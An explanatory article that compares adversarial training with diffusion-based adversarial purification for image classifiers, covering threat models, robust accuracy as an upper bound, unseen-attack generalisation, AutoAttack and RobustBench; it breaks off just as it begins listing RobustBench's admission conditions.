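# Comparing adversarial training with adversarial purification fairly: seen attacks, weak attacks and the choice of test suite

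## Adversarial examples, the two defences and the measure of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network correctly labels a photograph as a ship, but labels it as a frog after an attacker changes the pixel colours by amounts a person would hardly notice. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have proposed many defences since, but other researchers broke most of them soon after publication.

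Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against attacks. It trains the model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Adversarial purification, which has drawn growing attention in recent years, leaves the model unchanged and instead processes each input at test time to remove any adversarial change before classification. It usually does this with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic data. Papers on both defences report a percentage called robust accuracy, but whether these percentages are comparable depends on how robust accuracy is defined.

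### What the attacker may do

A defence makes sense only against a stated attacker, and the description of that attacker is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually to cause any wrong answer, though some attackers want a particular one.

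Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make. Write $x$ for the image as a list of numbers, $\delta$ for the change, and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed changes. Two sets dominate the research:

$$\Delta_\infty = \{\delta : \max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \Delta_2 = \{\delta : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2} \le \varepsilon\}$$

The ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Most results in this field come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual ℓ∞ limit is ε = 8/255 when these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to 8 levels each. The usual ℓ2 limit is ε = 0.5.

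Neither set contains the other. Changing every number by the full 8/255 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An attacker who changes only one number can move it by 127 levels within the ℓ2 limit, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A score under one limit therefore does not measure robustness under the other.

Both limits are rather crude approximations of "a change too small to alter what the picture shows". A real attacker could rotate the picture or stick something on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers bound by these limits match real threats poorly, but defend using them because a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

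A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture, the weights (the numbers that training sets) and how the defence works. A black-box attacker does not, and has to either query the system and observe its outputs, or compute the change on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Carlini and colleagues want defences tested against the white-box attacker because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. A defence may still keep a small, replaceable secret, such as random numbers that it draws afresh at each run.

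Full knowledge of a defence helps an attacker little unless the attack uses it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and restricted only by the threat model.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer for image $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that formula:

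$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each image, the inner maximum finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on these worst cases. If that average were nearly zero, practically no allowed change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to search for one.

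Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the ℓ∞ limit, the update from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$$

The attacker starts from a random point inside the limit and computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. The update uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the same step size $\alpha$. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the limit. The attacker repeats these steps from the new point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original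 image.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of 2 levels each, with ε at 8 levels. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. For each batch of training images, they ran this attack against the current network, then updated the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which such an update reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions, so the case for the method rests on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

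The same paper gives a reason to think PGD is a good enough approximation. It reports that when PGD was started from 100,000 random points for a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The paper therefore conjectures that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

The weights of an adversarially trained model thus depend on the attack used in training as well as on the photographs. The type of change, ε and the algorithm that generates the training examples all affect them, and the algorithm alone can matter a great deal. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM instead of PGD at larger values of ε, the network overfitted to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD, although the allowed set $\Delta$ was the same in both cases.

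The PGD-trained network did much better, but its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the wider of the two networks after ordinary training. Its accuracy under seven-step PGD depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It was 86.0% when the attacker computed the changes on an ordinarily trained version of the network, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy of the defended network, and 50.0% when the attacker used the defended network itself.

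### Adversarial purification

A purifier is a function $T$ that takes an image and returns an image. With an ordinary classifier $f$, the defended system is $f(T(x))$. Ideally, $T$ would turn the attacked image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ back into the original, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* that this is almost impossible and also unnecessary. The classifier only needs to give $T(x_{\mathrm{adv}})$ the right label. The defender can't optimise for that directly, because neither the right label nor the clean image is available at test time. Designers therefore aim instead to move the input towards images to which a generative model assigns high probability, without moving it very far.

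The best-known purifier of this kind is DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to undo the gradual addition of random noise to images. Its time variable $t$ runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure begins by adding noise to the input up to a chosen time $t^*$:

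$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_{\mathrm{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z$$

Here $z$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The second step runs the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in many small moves. In each move, the model estimates which direction makes the noisy image more probable, shifts the image that way and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier, which needs no retraining, then labels the result.

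For CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set $t^* = 0.1$. Under the noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023) give for such models in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the picture keeps about 95% of its strength and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the usual scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. The attacker's limit of 8 levels is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large as the biggest change the attacker can make to any one value. The ship, which fills much of the frame, remains recognisable.

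Everything hangs on $t^*$. If it is too small, the adversarial pattern survives the noise and the model restores it along with the rest of the picture; at $t^* = 0$ the attacked image passes through untouched. If it is too large, the noise wipes out the content as well, and the model produces a perfectly clean picture of something else. Nie and colleagues have a theorem for each side. One states that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow steadily more alike as the noise increases, which favours a large $t^*$. The other bounds, with high probability, the distance between the purified image and the original:

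$$\|T(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*)$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\gamma$ is zero at $t^* = 0$ and grows with it. This bound is smallest with no purification, so the case for adding noise rests on the first theorem. Neither theorem gives the best value of $t^*$, which was found by trial. In the experiments, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as $t^*$ increased, while clean accuracy only fell, for instance from 91.0% at $t^* = 0.075$ to 89.0% at $t^* = 0.1$. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, doubt that any setting resolves the conflict. They argue that clean and attacked images often still differ noticeably after noise is added, and that enough noise to hide the difference would ruin the picture.

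Training DiffPure's diffusion model requires no attacks, which is the method's main appeal. But purification is slow at test time, and it makes the system harder to attack whether or not adversarial examples exist. A gradient attack on $f(T(x))$ must backpropagate through every denoising step, and a straightforward implementation needs memory that grows with the number of steps. The random noise also gives the attacker a different gradient on every run.

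### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

Let $F$ stand for the whole defended system, whether that is an adversarially trained $f$ or the combination $f(T(\cdot))$. Robust accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$R(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts towards the score only if the system classifies it correctly under every allowed change in $\Delta$. For a defence that draws random noise, one can replace the bracket with the probability of a correct answer.

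Checking every change is hopeless. With 17 possible levels for each of 3,072 numbers, a single CIFAR-10 picture has something like $10^{3780}$ permitted variants. Cleverer exact methods do not scale either: the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general algorithm is known, even for networks with one layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard that ranks defences within fixed threat models. Researchers therefore run an attack $A$, which returns one change per image, and count the images that the system still gets right:

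$$R_A(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x_i+A(x_i))=y_i\big] \;\ge\; R(F)$$

The inequality holds for each image, because a minimum cannot exceed the value at any particular point. A successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack means either that no adversarial example exists or that the attack missed it. Both cases count in the defence's favour, so the measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

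The error from using a weak attack can only make a defence look more robust than it is, and testing on more images does not correct it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with ordinary test error, where a sample of images may overstate or understate a model's performance and a larger sample reduces the error. They call the gap between true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

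The gap is often large. The white-box accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. All three figures are valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, so the lowest makes the others redundant. Li and colleagues list published and new evaluations of DiffPure at the same limit of 8/255, with accuracies ranging from 81.4% down to 45.6% depending on the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case.

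Certification methods can prove that no allowed change to a given image fools a model, which gives a lower bound on robustness. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their benchmark because they often underestimate robustness badly. In practice, people therefore compare upper bounds, which don't establish which true value is higher unless both bounds are close to the true values.

### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

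One of the defences may have been trained on the type of attack used to test it. Nie and colleagues raise this about their own results table, where the rival models had trained for the type of bounded change used in the evaluation and DiffPure had not. The trained model's score may still accurately measure its robustness within $\Delta$, but it may be a poor guide to robustness outside $\Delta$, and testing with a stronger attack inside the same limits will not reveal that.

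Or the other defence may not have been properly attacked, in which case its score is wrong even within the stated limits. Uesato and colleagues give an early example. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, the purifier PixelDefend scored 75% and an adversarially trained network 47%. Uesato and colleagues then attacked both with a method that estimates gradients from the system's outputs, so it does not need to differentiate through the purifier. PixelDefend dropped below 10% while the trained network stayed close to 47%, reversing the ranking.

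Lee and Kim suspect a general bias here, since the common white-box attacks were developed around adversarial training and nobody had shown that they were the most effective against diffusion-based purifiers. A later survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), reports that attacks which follow the gradient through the full denoising chain can break diffusion-based purifiers for images, but that no one has yet published a successful adaptive attack on DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main ones for text.

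## The case that adversarial training scores too high on attacks it has seen

The complaint that adversarial training has an unearned advantage in standard tests comes mainly from researchers who build purifiers. Zhang and colleagues make it most bluntly. Their purifier, COUP, leaves out DiffPure's noise-adding step and, while denoising an image, pushes it towards images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, COUP scored 73.05%, ahead of every adversarially trained model in the paper's table. Zhang and colleagues still argue that "it is unfair to compare our COUP with the adversarial training algorithm". Their reason is that COUP is built without assumptions about the attack, whereas the adversarially trained models were trained to resist the attack used in the test.

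"Attack" here means the type and size of the change, not the algorithm that finds it. A model may train on PGD examples and be tested with AutoAttack, but both algorithms search the same set Δ of allowed changes. The test photographs are new to both defences, but changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value are new only to the purifier, whose diffusion model learned from clean pictures. The adversarially trained model's score therefore measures only how well it resists the kind of change it trained on. Defenders cannot choose which kind of change an attacker will make, so if the model does badly on other kinds, its score overstates the protection it gives.

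Other papers on purification make similar criticisms. Nie and colleagues call poor generalisation to unseen attacks the main drawback of adversarial training. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, say that it tends to overfit the adversarial examples seen during training. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists two major limitations of adversarial training: poor transfer to unseen attacks and the computation that training requires. It also points out that attackers can use diffusion models to produce changes that aren't bound by any pixel limit.

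### Swapping the limits

To test their claim, Zhang and colleagues took two versions of what they considered the best adversarially trained model available, one trained for the ℓ∞ limit and the other for the ℓ2 limit. They attacked each version under both limits with APGD-ce, a form of PGD that sets its own step size and is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Each version did much worse under the limit it had not trained for, a result the paper shows in a bar chart and calls a "severe robustness drop". Because the attack algorithm was the same throughout, the drop must come from the change of limit.

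The experiment supports the complaint about the trained model, but it also casts doubt on COUP's lead. The adversarially trained model in the swap test, which had trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model, is missing from the tables where COUP comes first. It scored 70.90% under APGD-ce, while the best adversarially trained model in the ℓ∞ table scored 65.24% under AutoAttack. These figures aren't directly comparable, because AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if it survives all four attacks. Even so, COUP's lead over the best adversarially trained model was probably smaller than it appears in the table.

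Zhang and colleagues also combined the two defences by passing COUP's purified images to the ℓ∞-trained classifier. Accuracy under APGD-ce rose from 70.90% to 77.15%. The gain is useful in practice, but the combined system is no longer free of assumptions about the attack, because its classifier was trained on ℓ∞ changes.

### DiffPure's first results

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the original DiffPure paper by Nie and colleagues, which first compares the two defenses on the kind of attack used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, DiffPure in front of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 classifier scored 70.64% under AutoAttack, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design scored 65.24% without extra training data. With a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure led by 4.7 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and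 more varied photographs, it led by 3.0 to 7.7 points at a limit of 4/255, depending on the classifier.

With the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 78.58% and the best comparable adversarially trained model 78.32%. With the larger network, the adversarially trained model was slightly ahead, at 80.86% against 80.60%. Because attacking DiffPure is so slow, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen test images, which gives each score a standard error of about two points. The ℓ2 results are therefore a tie, but the ℓ∞ lead of 5.4 points is probably more than sampling noise.

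These are the scores as first published. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with gradients from the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every denoising step. They averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. Later work showed that these gradients were weak.

If the scores are taken at face value, the case is strong. DiffPure matched or beat adversarial training on the kind of attack that the adversarially trained models had seen in training and DiffPure had not. Nie and colleagues then tested attacks that were new to the trained models too.

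### Attacks outside the trained set

Nie and colleagues used three types of change in this comparison. Two were the familiar ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds, with the ℓ2 limit set to 1, twice the usual size. The third was spatial distortion, using an attack called StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours directly. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s. For the rival defences, Nie and colleagues copied scores from earlier papers, mainly one from 2021 by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi.

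The table below gives the main results, as percentages on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues reprinted the comparison two years later and added the row for training on all three types. "Seen" marks a type of change the model had trained on.

| Defence | Clean images | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 1 | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with ℓ∞ changes | 86.8 | 49.0 (seen) | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Training with ℓ2 changes | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 (seen) | 7.8 |
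| Training with spatial distortion | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 (seen) |
| Training with all three | 84.0 | 25.7 (seen) | 30.5 (seen) | 40.0 (seen) |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Nie and colleagues print the scores on seen threats in grey to signal that a defence should be judged by its other scores. The three models trained on a single type of change average 50.2% on the type they had seen and 11.9% on the types they had not. The gap is widest for the model trained on spatial distortion, which scores 53.9% on that attack and practically zero on the other two. An attacker who can choose among the three types will pick the one the defence handles worst, so against such an attacker a defence can achieve at most its lowest score. That score is 4.8% for the ℓ∞-trained model and 55.0% for DiffPure.

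The same numbers show that the claim is easy to overstate. Nie and colleagues write that most adversarial training methods can defend only against the specific attack they trained with, but the ℓ2-trained model classified 39.5% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, only 9.5 points behind the model trained for it. An ordinary classifier scores zero under all three attacks, so even the ℓ∞-trained model's 19.2% under ℓ2 is a gain. Transfer between the two pixel limits was partial and uneven, and there was almost none between pixel changes and spatial distortion.

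The adversarially trained models here were also far from the best. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 49.0% on the attack it was trained against, whereas the best WideResNet-28-10 in the same paper scored 65.24%. DiffPure's 21-point lead on the ℓ∞ attack is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with the strongest adversarial training. Under spatial distortion, it led the model trained against that attack by only 1.1 points, which is well within sampling error.

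### Stronger training, same gap

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, give numbers that bear on whether a better trained model also does better on unseen changes. They list four large networks, all adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ limit, with their scores under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. The ℓ1 limit bounds the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes.

| Trained model, by source | ℓ∞ (seen) | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
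|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, first model | 65.92 | 8.26 | 27.56 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.26 | 12.06 | 32.29 |
| Gowal and colleagues, second model | 66.18 | 9.76 | 28.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |

The newest model, from Wang and colleagues in 2023, scored 4.8 points higher under ℓ∞ than the first model in the table, 1.4 points higher under ℓ2 and 0.2 points higher under ℓ1. The model with the lowest ℓ∞ score has the highest score on both unseen attack types, ℓ2 and ℓ1. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but choosing among these four by ℓ∞ score would have meant passing over the one that did best on both unseen types.

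Huang and colleagues also apply the distinction to their own purifier. They trained it against ℓ∞ attacks, so they classify its ℓ∞ score as a result on a seen threat.

### Why robustness stays close to the trained set

This is partly because adversarial training minimises the highest loss that the attacker can reach within Δ. Changes outside Δ are not part of that objective, so training does not penalise errors on them. Any protection against them is a side effect, and its extent depends on how the sets of changes overlap.

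The two pixel limits overlap only partly. In a space with one dimension for each of the 3,072 values, the ℓ∞ set is a box around the original picture and the ℓ2 set is a ball of radius 0.5. The corners of the box are 1.74 from the centre, far outside the ball, and the ball extends past the faces of the box.

The two limits therefore favour different attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can make small changes to every value in the picture and gains nothing by leaving one unchanged. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change only about 254 of the 3,072 values by the full 8 levels. The attacker could instead change 63 values by 16 levels each, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

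Training under one limit can leave a model open to attacks under the other. Suppose a classifier could tell ships from frogs by either of two rules, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1. One rule uses a single pixel value, which in a certain picture is 0.1 from the threshold between the classes. The other uses the average of all 3,072 values, which is 0.02 from its threshold.

An ℓ∞ attacker can move any value by 8/255, or 0.031, and by moving them all in the same direction can shift the average by the same amount. That isn't enough to defeat the single-value rule, but it does defeat the averaging rule. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 0.5 can move the single value by 0.5, which easily defeats the first rule. The best they can do against the average is to spread the change evenly, and this shifts it by

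$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.009$$

which leaves the averaging rule intact. Training under ℓ∞ would favour the single-value rule and training under ℓ2 would favour the averaging rule, so each would pick the one that fails under the other limit. Real networks combine a great many features of both kinds, which fits the partial transfer in DiffPure's comparison.

Enlarging one set until it contains the other doesn't help. To cover every ℓ2 change of length 0.5, the ℓ∞ limit would have to be 0.5, half the full range of a pixel value. An attacker with that limit could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

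Spatial distortion is even further from what the pixel limits describe. A person would barely notice a ship shifting by one pixel, but where its white hull meets dark water, the shift may change the colour values by 200 levels, which is 25 times the ℓ∞ limit. If all three colour values of just one pixel change by that much, the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.36, which exceeds even the larger ℓ2 limit of 1.

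### Training on more kinds of change

Lin and colleagues doubt that it is practical to train on every type of change one is worried about, because the types differ so much and people keep inventing new ones. The row they added supports the first reason. The model trained on all three types scored 25.7%, 30.5% and 40.0%, which is 23, 17 and 14 percentage points below the models that specialised in each. It did handle the full range of types better, since its lowest score was 25.7% and no specialist's lowest score was above 7.8%.

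The complaint applies less well to perceptual adversarial training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their model on changes whose visible difference, as judged by a neural network, stayed below a limit. They did not train it on any of the three types of change in the test, yet it scored higher on each of them than the model trained on all three. Adversarial training can therefore carry over to new types of change if the set it trains on is broad enough. The model scored 4.4 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist on clean accuracy and 18.8 points lower on ℓ∞ robustness. Its lowest score, 30.2%, was also far below DiffPure's published 55.0%.

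The complaint is valid as a warning about how to read a score. A robust accuracy of 65% or 70% under the ℓ∞ limit is a poor guide to the same model's accuracy under ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes, and almost no guide to its accuracy under spatial distortion. Nie and colleagues are right to separate results on seen attacks from results on unseen ones, and people who quote a single number for an adversarially trained model should say which changes it covers.

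### The purifier's own score

The argument about seen attacks cannot settle whether DiffPure really classifies 70% of attacked images correctly. A defence that was not trained on any attack can still have a weakness that a better attack would find. The three DiffPure scores in the comparison on unseen threats all relied on the same method of computing gradients, so if that method was weak, all three may be too high. Testing more types of change with the same method would not reveal the problem, because the new scores would be too high as well.

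The idea of a purifier that assumes nothing about the attack is also somewhat idealised. Nie and colleagues set the noise level $t^*$ to 0.1 for the ℓ∞ test, 0.075 for the ℓ2 test and 0.125 for the comparison on unseen threats, and it is debatable whether this tuning counts as having seen the attack. The more serious doubt is about where the robustness comes from.

One of DiffPure's own experiments suggests that a weak attack may have inflated its robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues kept the diffusion model and the noise level of 0.1 but replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, far below the 65.24% of the best adversarially trained model. They suggest that randomness makes the defence stronger, and this may be partly true. But robust accuracy would fall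 in the same way if the random steps had mainly given the attack poor gradients to follow. In that case, the extra 31 points would reflect the weakness of the attack at least as much as the strength of the defence.

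## The case for scoring within a declared threat model, and how RobustBench does it

Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, consider it fair to test a model on the kind of change it was trained for. They match each leaderboard's threat model to the one used to train the submitted models, and count this among the benchmark's advantages over earlier ones. They also repeat Carlini's complaint that an older benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested defences under threat models they had not been trained for. In their view, the scores on seen threats, which Nie and colleagues printed in grey, are the ones that test the robustness claimed for a defence.

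The designer of a defence states what the attacker may do and claims that the system will withstand that attacker. Robust accuracy is defined as a minimum over the allowed set Δ, and the definition has no term for how the system was built. On this argument, a designer who prepares for Δ is no more cheating than an engineer who designs a fire door knowing that inspectors will test it with fire. The score covers only attacks in Δ, so anyone concerned about other attacks needs a different test, just as a fire rating doesn't tell a buyer whether the door will keep out burglars.

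Knowing Δ during training doesn't reveal the test perturbations, because the attacker computes each one after training, from the model's final weights and an image that wasn't in the training set. The designers of a purifier can also use Δ, as Nie and colleagues did when they chose a different noise level for each threat model.

This view does not inherently favour adversarial training. If the declared attacker may use any of the three types of change in DiffPure's comparison, the ℓ∞-trained model scores at most 4.8%. Researchers who object to the usual ℓ∞ tables could therefore make most of their case by declaring a broader attacker. But they can't declare types of change that nobody has invented yet, which are part of what worries Lin and colleagues.

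### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Scoring the worst case takes a thorough search of Δ, and the result shouldn't depend on the skill of whoever runs it. PGD users have to pick a step size, and a bad choice makes a defence look robust. The user has often built the defence, and so has little reason to keep looking for a setting that breaks it. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, fixes every setting in advance. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed.

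The sequence begins with APGD-ce, the form of PGD that Zhang and colleagues used in their swap test. It raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. It takes 100 steps and starts with a step size of 2ε, which is 16 levels at the usual limit, enough to move a pixel value across its whole allowed range. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, the algorithm checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

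The attack thus takes large steps for as long as they help, then searches more closely around the best candidate it has found. A larger budget spreads the same schedule over more steps, so the step size needs no tuning. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Using cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that was most often the strongest. The main benefit is that one run of APGD replaces trying several PGD settings.

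Cross-entropy itself can fail on an overconfident network. When the network gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. One can produce this effect in any network by multiplying its logits, the raw class scores $z$ behind the probabilities, by a large constant, and this doesn't change a single decision. Croce and Hein therefore also run APGD with a loss they call the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

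$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$ at a time:

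$$L_{\mathrm{DLR},\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The new denominator is needed because the old one would fix the loss at −1 whenever the target class ranked third. The attack tries nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Changing the loss greatly lowers the measured accuracy of some models. A network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under APGD-ce, but only 41.2% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

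The other two attacks search differently. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between its true class and a target class. At each step it treats the boundary as flat. The image counts as broken if the change it finds is within ε.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and uses only the network's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 it is usually the weakest of the four attacks, but it can succeed where a defence has made the gradients useless. Xiao and colleagues' network, for instance, replaces a standard step with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its accuracy stayed at the clean level of 79.3% under FAB, but fell to 32.3% under the stronger of the two APGD attacks and to 20.4% under Square Attack.

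Running the attacks in sequence scores the worst case for each image. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC for averaging over attacks instead, and Croce and Hein's figures show how an average can mislead. A 2019 model trained by bilateral adversarial training scored 69.6%, 29.7%, 29.1% and 66.8% under the four attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.8%, 44.3%, 44.8% and 53.1%. The 2019 model has the higher average, at 48.8% against 46.7%. But if an attacker can choose the attack for each image, the 2019 model scores 26.9% and Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0%.

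The second set of scores also bears on the complaint about seen attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained their network only on changes found by PGD. If it had merely learned to resist PGD, one would expect FAB, which searches quite differently, to find many more adversarial examples. But FAB did no better than APGD-ce. The network's robustness therefore covers the ℓ∞ set in general, at least as far as tests with four rather different algorithms can show.

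Croce and Hein adapt their attack suite for randomised defences. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and uses the untargeted versions of both losses. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the defence. Because this is slow, they reduce its iterations from 5,000 to 1,000. They omit FAB because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness is enough to restore the correct answer. The final score is an average over five runs.

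### What happened to the published scores

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models, and all but one scored lower than published. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The exception scored 0.03 points higher than published. Its designers had tested it with a form of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

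Under AutoAttack, most models close to plain adversarial training lost only a few points. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, fell from a published 47.0% to 44.0%. The large falls often came from models published as improvements on it. Adversarial interpolation training fell from 68.7%, almost 22 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, to 36.5%, more than 7 points below it. Four models with published scores between 15.5% and 64.3% scored less than 0.3%.

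Randomised defences did worse. Croce and Hein list nine results from three papers, and all nine fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. The JEM-10 model fell from 47.6% to 9.9%.

AutoAttack's scores are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Certified models are among the few that let us check how tight the bound is, because they also have a proven lower bound. One such model, trained to recognise handwritten digits, scored 93.96% under AutoAttack and has a proven lower bound of 93.32%. A similar CIFAR-10 model scored 32.64% and has a proven lower bound of 32.24%, according to RobustBench. AutoAttack therefore missed successful attacks on at most 0.64% of the test images in the first case and 0.4% in the second. But models built to be easy to certify may also be easy to attack well, so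 these two cases are weak evidence about defences whose gradients are hard to use.

### Which defences RobustBench admits

RobustBench publicly ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it has separate leaderboards for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.5. It also ranks ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255 and the test uses a fixed sample of 5,000 images. Other leaderboards rank models by their accuracy on common corruptions such as fog, averaged over types and severities because no attacker is choosing the worst one.

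Croce and colleagues admit a defence only if it satisfies three conditions.

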